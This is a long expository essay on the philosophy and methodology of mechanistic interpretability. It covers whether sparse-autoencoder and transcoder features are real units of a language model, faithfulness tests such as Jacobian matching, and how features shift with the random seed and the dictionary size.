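Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1940s, when they explained behaviour by drives, habits and other inner states. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) argued that psychologists were confusing two kinds of concept. An intervening variable is a summary of measurable facts. Electrical resistance is an example, because giving a wire's resistance just means saying how much current a given voltage will produce. A hypothetical construct, such as the electron, is something that is thought to exist in addition to the measurements.

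MacCorquodale and Meehl gave three ways to tell intervening variables from hypothetical constructs. We can define an intervening variable entirely in terms of measurable quantities. If the laws connecting those quantities are true, so are statements about the variable. And we can calculate its value just by grouping the terms in those laws. None of this is true of hypothetical constructs. For example, if we assume that gases consist of small moving particles, we can derive the law that a gas's pressure times its volume is constant, but we can't derive the existence of the particles from the law. MacCorquodale and Meehl call what the particles add "surplus meaning".

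Their main example was a formula by the psychologist Clark Hull for "habit strength", the strength of a learned response:

habit strength = M · (1 − e^(−kw)) · e^(−jt) · e^(−ut′) · (1 − e^(−iN))

Here w is the size of the reward, t is the delay before it, t′ is the time between the signal and the response, N is the number of rewards, and the other letters are constants. Hull named the whole product "habit strength". He could have named the last bracket alone "cumulative reinforcement", or grouped the other factors differently. MacCorquodale and Meehl count 15 alternative sets of variables, one for each way to group the four factors. All 15 make the same predictions, so asking which set is true is pointless, and the only reason to choose one is convenience. If Hull had also meant that habit strength is a state of the nervous system, that claim could be false even if his formula were perfect.

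We can apply the distinction to three claims about feature 2,117, whose label is "deception":

- *"Feature 2,117 had the value 5.2 at this word."* This is an intervening variable. The value follows from the recorded activation and the encoder's formula, so no one can accept those and deny the claim.
- *"Feature 2,117 is active on texts about deception and seldom on others."* This is also an intervening variable, though the claim could easily be false. It states a regularity that connects a calculated number with something readers can judge in the text, and it says nothing about why the regularity holds.
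- *"Feature 2,117 is the model's representation of deception, which it uses to decide what to write."* This is a hypothetical construct. Both of the other claims could be true and this one false, for example if later layers ignored the feature.

People slip easily from the first claim to the third. MacCorquodale and Meehl describe the same slip with Freud's "libido", which began as a collective name for sexual needs and became a substance that flows and gets dammed up, without anyone announcing the change or offering evidence for it. The word "feature" makes this mistake easier. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use it both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for a property of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. When someone reports finding "a deception feature", it is often unclear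 whether they have found a direction that correlates with deceptive texts or one that the network uses to represent deception.

MacCorquodale and Meehl also required a hypothetical construct to be compatible with what is known at the next level down. They objected to the hydraulic libido because the nervous system contains no pipes of fluid. Psychologists in 1948 knew too little about the brain to apply this requirement often. For neural networks, we know the next level down completely. Suppose someone claims that a later neuron responds directly to a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8), and the neuron's input weights are (0.8, −0.6). The feature's direct contribution to the neuron is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so the claim is false. The third kind of claim therefore goes beyond the recorded activations, but we can check part of what it adds by inspecting the weights.

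### Real patterns and two rival dictionaries

In his essay *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett took a position between treating a pattern as a summary and treating it as an entity. He held that a pattern is really present in data if the data can be described in less space than it takes to list every item, whether or not anyone has found that description. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A certain group of five cells, called a glider, repeats its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. The rule already determines every cell, so gliders add nothing to the grid, but someone who knows about them can predict where one will be in 400 steps without calculating the steps in between. Similarly, an interpretability researcher has a complete low-level account of a model and wants a shorter one.

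Dennett's test can accept two different dictionaries for the same layer. Suppose a layer represents texts in 100 languages on 100 topics, and each activation is the sum of a language direction and a topic direction, with all the directions perpendicular and of length 1. Dictionary A has 200 features, such as "French" and "cooking", while dictionary B has 10,000, such as "cooking in French". Both reproduce every activation perfectly. With enough texts, both are also much shorter than a list of all the activations, so both describe real patterns by Dennett's test.

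Dictionary A is shorter than B because it stores only 200 directions. Specifying a text takes the same amount of information with either dictionary, since A requires two choices from 100 options each and B requires one choice from 10,000. But the usual sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of the active features, is 2 for A and about 1.4 for B. SAE training could therefore favour B, even though A is the better pattern by Dennett's standard. If the training texts included no French recipes, A could still describe one, but B would have no feature for it and could not rebuild the activation exactly.

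In practice, dictionaries might not differ so clearly. One might be shorter and the other more accurate, or they might fail on different texts. Dennett accepted a similar result for beliefs, holding that two people could describe someone's beliefs differently, and even make different predictions, without any deeper fact that made one of them right. On this view, two rival dictionaries could both be real, but it would be wrong to speak of "the" deception feature.

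I think Dennett's test is a good way to decide whether a pattern exists, but we have to choose its data carefully. Languages and topics are patterns in the texts themselves, so a short description of the activations might reveal more about the texts than about how the network works. To learn about the network, we should also include what later neurons do with the activations. If a later neuron responds to French on every topic, Dictionary A can describe its input with one connection, while B needs 100. If another responds only to French recipes, B gives the simpler description.

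### Are features the network's own units?

The most ambitious answer, which some researchers call the strong feature hypothesis, is that a network represents every variable in its computation as a direction and that each of these directions has a single meaning people can understand. If both claims were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the network completely, and engineers could check its safety by going through the catalogue. There is considerable evidence for a weaker version, that networks represent many things as directions. But a long list of successful examples does little to support the strong version, because researchers find the cases their tools can detect.

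One reason to doubt the strong version is that it isn't clear what counts as a single meaning. "Dog" might be one concept or a combination of all the breeds. Another is that some variables may have no meaning outside the computation. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but someone who saw only the program's inputs and outputs would struggle to say what the counter stands for.

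A system can also behave as if it knew something without representing it anywhere, which Dennett called tacit representation. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a long search through possible continuations favoured it, and may not store the reason in any single place. This shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but it is weak evidence about language models because AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure that runs around its network. Still, if a model could pursue a goal without a feature for it, a complete catalogue of features would not show that the model was safe.

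A more modest position treats features as a useful basis for description, like lines of latitude and longitude. Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. They think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. Biologists similarly study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without deciding which level is the real one. This is persuasive for descriptions at different levels, since descriptions of an organ and of its cells are compatible. But two dictionaries for the same layer can give conflicting accounts of which features a later neuron responds to, and those accounts still conflict even if each dictionary is useful for a different purpose.

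### Explanations inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a realist position they call the explanatory view. They think a network that performs well on new data contains an explanation of its own behaviour, the "ur-explanation", made up of the representations it learned and the computations it performs on them. A researcher's account is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the network's own.

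They argue for this in two stages, both adapted from the argument that science's success would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. First, networks make accurate predictions about new data, which would be a miracle if their internal representations did not roughly correspond to the structure of the world. Second, suppose a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and experiments confirm that those activations work as representations. It would be another miracle if the researcher's explanation were unrelated to the one in the network.

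The argument gives some reason to expect structure worth looking for. But a network could capture the structure of the world without dividing it into separate features, and the false theory of caloric also made successful predictions. The second stage has a more specific problem. Dictionaries A and B both match every activation in the layer exactly, so a match cannot show which one the network uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but their argument supports at most the claim that such an explanation exists. They also concede that the statistical tests researchers use in practice may be much too weak to establish explanatory faithfulness.

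### The replacement model as a laboratory animal

In a replacement model, features are built-in parts that researchers can read off as easily as neurons. They need inference only to draw conclusions about the original model from the replacement. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), a paper mainly about tools that describe activations in English, compares this step to biologists' use of model organisms, such as mice, to learn about other species. In both cases, researchers study a manageable substitute and assume that it resembles what they care about. Šekrst and Geld say that people often question this assumption but seldom test it.

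In some ways, the case for replacement models is weaker than the comparison suggests. Mice and humans have common ancestors, so biologists have reason to expect similar mechanisms before running any experiment. A transcoder shares no ancestry with the network and resembles it because it was trained to produce similar outputs. In another way, the case is stronger, because researchers can examine both networks in full, whereas biologists cannot inspect every cell of a living human.

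Researchers can also test the replacement model's predictions on the original model. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers suppressed a "Texas" feature and put a "California" feature in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". The answer came from the original model, so the replacement model's prediction could have been wrong. Šekrst and Geld therefore accept that the test is partly independent, but add that the features still belong to the transcoder.

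### What evidence would decide

No single measurement defines what counts as a feature of a network. Psychologists face the same difficulty with traits such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) call this the problem of construct validity, which researchers must investigate whenever no criterion fully defines the quality they want to measure. They then have to ask what else should be true if the construct is right.

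If features are the network's own units, methods with different assumptions should find the same ones, much as Perrin's methods gave the same value for Avogadro's number. The features should also make the later weights simpler to describe. Changing a feature should have the effect its supposed role implies, while a change of the same size along an arbitrary direction should not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a condition from earlier work on representation, that the network must be able to misrepresent. If a direction represents French, adding it to the activations for an English text should lead the model to treat the text as French.

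If features are only a useful basis, the best dictionary should depend on the purpose, and one that is good for monitoring might be poor for predicting the effects of interventions. The strong feature hypothesis also predicts that as dictionaries improve, the part of the activations they fail to reproduce should matter less and less to what the model does. This prediction is easier to refute. A behaviour that still depended on that part, however large and accurate the dictionary became, would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

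Some disagreements may remain after all of this. Two dictionaries could be equally short, fit the weights equally well and predict the same result for every intervention. A realist could still insist that the network uses only one of them, but no experiment could show which, just as no experiment could show that the solar system is at rest in absolute space.

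## If a replacement gives the same outputs, does it work in the same way?

The simplest test of a replacement model is to run it and the original on the same text and compare their predictions. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this for an 18-layer language model. Their largest cross-layer transcoder for this model had 10 million features. When they replaced every MLP output with the transcoder's estimate, without corrections, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50 per cent of the test prompts.

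They drew the prompts at random from the Pile, a public collection of text, but kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly and with less than 80 per cent confidence. This removed the easy tokens, on which the two models would probably have agreed more often, so the figure does not estimate how often they agree on ordinary text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the result as a match on about 50 per cent of prompts from the Pile, which a reader could easily mistake for such an estimate.

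A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so two unrelated models would hardly ever agree by chance on prompts like these. A 50 per cent match rate therefore shows that the features capture much of what the original uses. On the other half of the prompts, what the features missed was enough to change the answer, partly because each layer's features receive inputs that earlier features have already distorted. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found a similar effect in an image model. Replacing only late layers kept performance close to the original's, but replacing every layer for every part of the image lowered it.

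### Other match rates and what they measure

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Qwen-3 models store and retrieve facts about a user, reports figures that look much better. The replacement models, with a separate transcoder for each layer, agreed with the originals' top token on 97.3 to 98.7 per cent of prompts, which is all but two to four of the 150 prompts used for each model. But every prompt stopped partway through a fixed format, and in one of the three tasks the model only had to choose between ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE, which is far easier to match than a choice from a whole vocabulary.

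*CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a "replacement score" of about 0.8 for the language models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. This score is the share of the influence on the output that an attribution graph can trace back to the prompt through features, without ending at a correction term. It doesn't measure how often the replacement's output matches the original model's.

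Comparing only the top token is also crude. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 51 and 49 per cent and the replacement gives them 49 and 51, that counts as a failure, though the predictions hardly differ. If the original gives 99 and 1 and the replacement gives 60 and 40, that counts as a success. A better measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which adds up p·ln(p/q) over all the tokens, where p is the original's probability for a token and q is the replacement's. It is 0.0008 in the first case and 0.46 in the second.

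*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that a replacement can closely match a model's predictions while reproducing its layers' outputs poorly. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear correction for the result. This reproduced the layers' outputs much less closely than transcoders did, but its predictions were closer to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. Adding terms to the correction improved the layer outputs but not the predictions. They had trained the correction partly to lower KL divergence, which makes its success on that measure less surprising. Still, some of what a transcoder reproduces seems to make no difference to what the model writes, and a good reconstruction score can't replace a test on outputs.

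### Why a local replacement model always matches

A local replacement model includes corrections, called error terms, that make its outputs match the original model's on its prompt, whatever the features are. Suppose one number in a layer's true output is 5.0 and the features give 4.2. The error term adds the missing 0.8. If the features gave 0, it would add 5.0. Even a dictionary of random directions would match exactly once the error terms were added, so the match is no evidence for the features.

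In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) list each substitution they make in an image generator and note that none changes the output on the input they are studying. They also store a correction for rounding differences in the attention sublayers.

Mao and colleagues do not say whether their replacement models included error terms when they measured agreement. If the models did, near-perfect agreement was guaranteed, and rounding could explain the few mismatches. They found no circuit for extracting facts in the smallest model, and argue that its 98.7 per cent agreement rules out a poor transcoder as the reason. But if error terms were making up for the transcoder's faults, a poor transcoder could still be the reason.

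The size of the error terms is more informative than the match in outputs. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model refusing a malware request written in scrambled letters and capitals. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words in the attribution graph were error terms. Nothing in a graph leads into an error term, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the words that caused it, even though the outputs matched exactly.

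An error term also stays fixed when the model's other values change. Suppose a change in an earlier layer raises the true value from 5.0 to 6.0 but raises the features' total only from 4.2 to 4.5. The local replacement model still adds the original error of 0.8, so it gives 5.3 instead of 6.0. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point, which is exact at that point and gets worse further away. They therefore judge mechanistic faithfulness by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects. They found that the effects diverged over many layers.

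### A feature that memorises one input

A transcoder can also misrepresent how a layer works for reasons other than its error terms. Chris Olah built a small example in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (August 2025), which he described as very preliminary work. He considers an SAE's features a valid description of an activation if they are readable and fit the activation. A transcoder with equally readable features and an equally small error can still be wrong, because the layer may compute its output in a different way.

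The layer in his example calculates absolute values. For each coordinate of the input, it computes

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

If x_i is 0.7, the first term gives 0.7 and the second gives 0. If x_i is −0.7, the two outputs swap. No coordinate affects any other. Olah trained transcoders on inputs whose coordinates were either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1, and the transcoders recovered these features almost exactly.

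He then made 5 per cent of the training inputs identical. The repeated input p had a 1 in each of its first three coordinates and 0 everywhere else, so we can write it as (1, 1, 1) and ignore the rest. The transcoder now learned a feature that responds to p and outputs p. With constants chosen for illustration, this feature is

p · ReLU(p·x − 2)

where p·x is the sum of the first three coordinates. At p the sum is 3, so the ReLU gives 1 and the feature outputs (1, 1, 1), which is correct. The honest way to produce this output takes three active features, one for each coordinate. A sparsity penalty that counts active features charges 3 for the honest version and 1 for the memorising one. The three honest features did not disappear from Olah's transcoder, but their directions shifted so that they no longer responded to p.

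The original layer has no special treatment of p, and the difference shows as soon as the input moves. If only the memorising feature is active near p, the outputs are:

| Input | True layer | Memorising feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

Training does little to correct these errors, because the memorising feature is active only when the first three coordinates add up to more than 2. If each coordinate is nonzero in a tenth of the random inputs, this happens in about one random input in 48,000, whereas the repeated input makes up one in 20 of all inputs.

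Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and found that memorising features depended on the product of the two. Language models' training text contains many repeated passages, and researchers always apply some pressure towards sparsity, so both conditions are likely to hold in practice. Language models also memorise some of those passages, and in those cases a memorising feature would describe the model correctly. The outputs on a repeated passage are the same whether or not the model memorised it.

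### Comparing Jacobians

Looking at how the outputs respond to small changes can separate the two cases. The table of these responses is called the Jacobian, and each entry gives the change in one output per unit of change in one input. Near p, all three inputs are positive, so the true layer computes y_i = x_i. Raising x₁ raises y₁ by the same amount and leaves y₂ and y₃ alone. The memorising feature gives every output the value x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2, so raising any input raises all three outputs equally. In the two Jacobians below, each bracket shows how one output responds to the three inputs:

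True layer: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

Memorising feature: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1)

Olah also favors the Jacobian because layers with different weights can compute the same function. For example, reordering the neurons doesn't change any output, and neither does doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and offset while halving its output weights. In a ReLU layer, the Jacobian at a given input is the sum, over the active neurons, of each neuron's output weights multiplied by its input weights. This sum stays the same under both changes, and it also reflects which neurons were active together.

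Jacobian matching adds a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians to the transcoder's training:

penalty = ‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two Jacobians. In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. In a layer with 2,560 inputs and outputs, like those of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobian has about 6.5 million entries for every token, far too many to calculate during training. Olah instead moves the input of both systems slightly in the same random direction and compares the responses. If the direction is (1, 1, 1), the responses in the example differ by (2, 2, 2), which has a squared length of 12. If one of the three signs is negative, the squared length is 4. The average over these four directions is 6, the same as the full penalty.

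In Olah's example, Jacobian matching removed the memorising feature, though the features for the three coordinates were still slightly off. He does not claim that it is the ideal solution, partly because training can lower the matching penalty without finding the right mechanism. For example, the feature ReLU(100x − 99.99) has an activation of only 0.01 at x = 1, so it adds little to a penalty on activation size, but its slope is 100. With an output weight of 0.01, it adds 0.0001 to the output and 1 to an entry of the Jacobian. Olah saw transcoders learn features like this, with large weights and very negative offsets. A sparsity penalty closer to a count of active features made them less of a problem.

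He also thinks that a perfect match may be undesirable. A network that uses superposition may spread one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things. The Jacobian would then contain one strong response for the active feature and nine weak ones that are only side effects of sharing neurons. A transcoder that matched all ten responses would be copying interference. A partial match is therefore hard to judge, because nobody knows how much of the difference should be there. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured an alignment of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a real layer and its transcoder, where 1 would be a perfect match, but even a good transcoder might score below 1.

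Even identical Jacobians would leave some doubt. The formula 2·ReLU(x) − x also gives the absolute value of every number and has the same slopes as the original formula. Comparing outputs or slopes could not tell the two apart, even though they are different calculations.

### What matching every layer rules out

Two procedures have less room to differ if their intermediate results must match as well as their outputs. Olah illustrates this with sorting algorithms. Starting from (3, 2, 1), one algorithm swaps neighbouring numbers and passes through (2, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 3) before it reaches (1, 2, 3). Another swaps the smallest number into first place and finishes in a single step. Both give the same result, but two algorithms whose memory had to match after every step would probably have to be the same algorithm.

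Transcoders have to meet a similar requirement, because they must reproduce the output of every layer and each has only one non-linear step in which to do it. This is a good reason to trust them more than a replacement trained only to match the final answer. The memorising feature shows that a transcoder can still work differently from the model within a single layer. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom to differ, because it must match each layer's output but doesn't have to compute it from the same earlier results.

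### How a two-step calculation became one step

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested this on a tiny network whose weights they had set by hand. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each of which is 1 or −1, and it decides whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Logicians write this as (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes four intermediate results:

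e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The four results therefore add up to 2 when the values differ in both pairs, 1 when they differ in only one pair and 0 when they differ in neither, so i is 1 only in the first case.

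Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity, none of its second-layer features was ever active. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true", and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. Another four handled inputs where the two values in one of the pairs were equal. An attribution graph would show the inputs producing the answer directly, whereas in the original model they produce it only through e, f, g and h. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, recovered both steps.

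The two accounts imply different results if someone sets e, f, g and h to zero just before the second layer. The original's answer becomes 0 for every input, but the cross-layer transcoder's answer stays the same because its first-layer features have already written it.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because an active feature can write to more layers with little increase in the penalty. In a common version, which Ameisen and colleagues also use, the penalty depends on the length of all the feature's output weights combined into one vector. If a feature writes equally strongly to nine layers, that length is only three times what it would be for one layer. Using a separate feature in each of the nine layers would result in a much larger penalty.

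Cross-layer transcoders are popular partly because they can merge steps. A network may strengthen the same feature over several layers, and one cross-layer feature can then stand for the whole chain. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a puzzle that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks what goes with Copenhagen. Per-layer transcoders showed a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features at layer 1, which made the graph much easier to read. But the per-layer version also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph showed none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way too, their cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to it.

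### Signs of the same problem in language models

No one knows the true steps a real language model takes, so the evidence there is less direct. Lange and colleagues trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small with otherwise matching settings. The per-layer version had a similar number of active features in every layer, while the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many in the first layer as in later ones. We would expect this if early features were taking the place of later ones.

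They also compared attribution graphs for several dozen prompts on Gemma 2 2B. Contributions to the output came from all depths with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder. This comparison is weaker than the one on GPT-2 because different groups trained the two sets of transcoders, so differences in training might explain some of the gap.

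The resulting explanations can differ substantially. Lange and colleagues studied how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" in the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" from the MIT licence, a short text that accompanies a lot of software. The per-layer graph included features for present-tense verbs in lists, which worked together with features that promote any form of "sell". This suggested that the model mostly applies general grammar and adds a little memorised text. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb features and suggested that the model simply recalls the licence.

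The verb features also responded to 11 of 20 new prompts that contained lists of verbs, and to none of 20 comparison prompts. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence that Lange and colleagues made up. This is fairly good evidence that the model has some general mechanism for verb forms, but weaker evidence that it relies on that mechanism to complete the real licence, which it might also have memorized. Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer account could be correct here.

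In two other cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less its weights resembled those of any single neuron in the original model. They call the result preliminary, and a feature could be faithful without resembling one neuron, so the result is consistent with the suspicion but doesn't confirm it.

Lange and colleagues suggest changing the penalty so that it applies separately to each layer a feature writes to, but they had not tried this. In the online discussion of their work, a reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were distributed across the layers.

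### Does it matter if the outputs agree?

Another reader in that discussion cared about unfaithfulness only so far as it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and wanted to see inputs on which the cross-layer transcoder and the original give different answers. Inputs other than 1 and −1 should produce such differences. For example, if a = 1, b = −0.5, c = 1 and d = −1, then e is 0.5 and g is 1, so the original's answer is 0.5. Nothing in the training on 16 inputs required the lookup table to give 0.5.

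The reply was that this sets the standard too low. Repeated addition and the multiplication method taught in school give the same product for any two whole numbers, so we can't tell from a calculator's answers which method it uses. A third participant asked why the missing step mattered, since one layer is enough to solve the task. The response was that the original model takes two steps, and a cross-layer transcoder is supposed to show how the original model solves the task.

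Which side is right depends on what the replacement is for. To predict outputs on new text, the replacement only has to generalise as the original does, and we can test that without knowing which steps the original uses. But a replacement with the wrong steps can mislead an engineer who uses it to plan a change inside the model, even if it has predicted every output correctly. Two methods of multiplication, for example, can give different answers if someone alters a number halfway through. The wrong steps can also mislead someone about whether the model worked out a result or retrieved it from memory.

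## Does a feature belong to the model or to the tool that found it?

An SAE always returns a dictionary, so finding a feature in one is poor evidence that the network contains such a unit. Researchers can retrain the SAE after changing something that should not matter, such as the random seed, the dictionary size or the text used to produce the activations, and look for the same feature again. If the feature disappears, it probably came more from the SAE than from the network.

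### When only one dictionary fits

Suppose a network's activations are points spread evenly over a plane. One dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). If features may have negative strengths, both dictionaries rebuild every point exactly. For example, the point (5, 0) is 5 times (1, 0), and also 3 times (0.6, 0.8) plus 4 times (0.8, −0.6). Any other pair of perpendicular directions would work equally well, so the activations give no reason to prefer one pair.

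Now suppose that every activation lies on one of the two axes. Both dictionaries still reconstruct every activation, but the first needs only one active feature for each and the second needs two. Allowing only one active feature rules out the second dictionary, so sparsity can single out one dictionary even when both reconstruct the activations equally well.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a theorem that gives conditions under which two dictionaries for the same data must be identical, apart from the order of their features and the length and sign of their directions. At most k features can be active at a time, the reconstruction must be exact, and the data must contain enough different combinations of features. Both dictionaries must also meet the spark condition, meaning that no two different codes with at most k active features give the same activation. A dictionary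 with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) breaks this condition at k = 2, because the codes (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both give (3, 4).

For a dictionary of d features with k active at a time, the theorem guarantees this result from a suitable set of k·C(d, k)² examples, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. With 16 features and 3 active, that is 940,800 examples. With 16,384 features and 32 active, the number has about 200 digits, so nobody can claim the theorem's guarantee for a language model. Far fewer examples may be enough in practice. In an artificial test with 16 features, Song and colleagues recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly from 50,000 random examples.

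The theorem also compares only dictionaries of the same size. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a result for different sizes in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that some sparse dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly, and that its features occur in every combination and at freely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, every other exact dictionary needs at least as many active features, and a smaller one must sometimes use at least twice as many. They give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents one word for the pair. That person can describe the pair with a single word, but describing a tree alone now takes a second word to remove the sidewalk.

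The assumption about strengths is easy to overlook. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a small case like that of the languages and topics. A network represents three colours and three shapes, and a dictionary can have six separate features or nine combinations, such as "blue square". The combinations are sparser, and they are exact if "blue" and "square" always have strength 1. But if the strengths vary independently, no single direction can rebuild both an activation with blue and square at 1 and another with blue at 2 and square at 1. Whether the larger dictionary is a real alternative therefore depends on how the strengths vary in the network, which nobody knows in advance.

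### Changing only the seed

Even if there is one best dictionary, training may not find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the outputs of one MLP sublayer in Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the seed that set their initial weights.

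Feature 500 in one dictionary has no particular connection to feature 500 in the other, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair the features. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching procedure, to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs paired it with the same feature, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

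By this rule, the two dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their features. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent. These figures are far above chance, because two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions almost never have a similarity above 0.2. Still, most features depended on the seed. Paulo and Belrose also compared nine dictionaries for Pythia and found that, on average, about 35 per cent of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

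Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A short description predicted when it would be active with a score of 0.865 out of 1, yet the feature it was paired with in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Someone who had trained only the second SAE would not have known that this feature could exist. A good label therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear when the SAE is retrained.

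Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs with a penalty on the total strength of the active features agreed more often than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose also found that the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, had started every SAE from the same seed. Another team had earlier used Gemma Scope to match features between neighbouring layers, and some of those matches may have come from the shared seed.

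One explanation for the instability is that different runs find the same set of dimensions but different axes within it, as in the evenly filled plane. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues that suggests this. The unstable features contributed little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, and they lay in small groups of dimensions that recurred from run to run. If this is right, the group of dimensions reflects something stable in the activations, but the individual features within it don't.

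Ghosh and colleagues also show that good reconstruction is weak evidence that features will recur. They trained an SAE on 500 million activations from Gemma 2 2B, then trained others on less data. An SAE trained on 5 million activations preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the full SAE, but only 2 per cent of its features matched the full SAE's. With 50 million activations, reconstruction was very close to that of the full SAE but only 29 per cent of the features matched, so someone who looked only at reconstruction would have stopped collecting data long before the features were stable.

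### Changing the size of the dictionary

Features also change when researchers enlarge the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, but a larger dictionary replaced it with three more specific features. This is called feature splitting, and it could be harmless, just as a more detailed map divides a region into districts. Leask and colleagues looked for changes that are harder to explain this way.

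They moved features one at a time from a dictionary of 1,536 features for GPT-2 small into one of 768. The 657 features with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstruction, which meant they had supplied missing information. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and no feature in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it much above 0.3. The other features mostly made reconstruction worse, because they repeated information the smaller dictionary already contained. Some of these resembled several of the smaller dictionary's features, so the larger dictionary had combined features as well as split them, as we would expect from the "blue square" example.

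Leask and colleagues then tried to take such combinations apart by training a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary instead of on activations. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. They then gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick that feature out of five. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

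The parts are clearly related to the whole, but the second SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation among the feature directions, and an SAE will break up any set of directions to some extent. The result shows that people can describe "Einstein" as a combination, but not that the network builds Einstein from these parts or that later layers ever respond to the parts separately. Leask and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion, which their evidence supports well: no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, so researchers should choose a size that suits the task.

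Peng and colleagues dispute the pessimistic reading of such results. They proved that if a network has a fixed set of true features, then under certain assumptions a dictionary too small to hold them all approximately recovers the most common ones, and a larger dictionary keeps these and adds rarer ones. Many features of a small dictionary should then persist in every larger one. A broad feature that disappears when the dictionary grows should also return once the dictionary has room for both it and its more specific versions.

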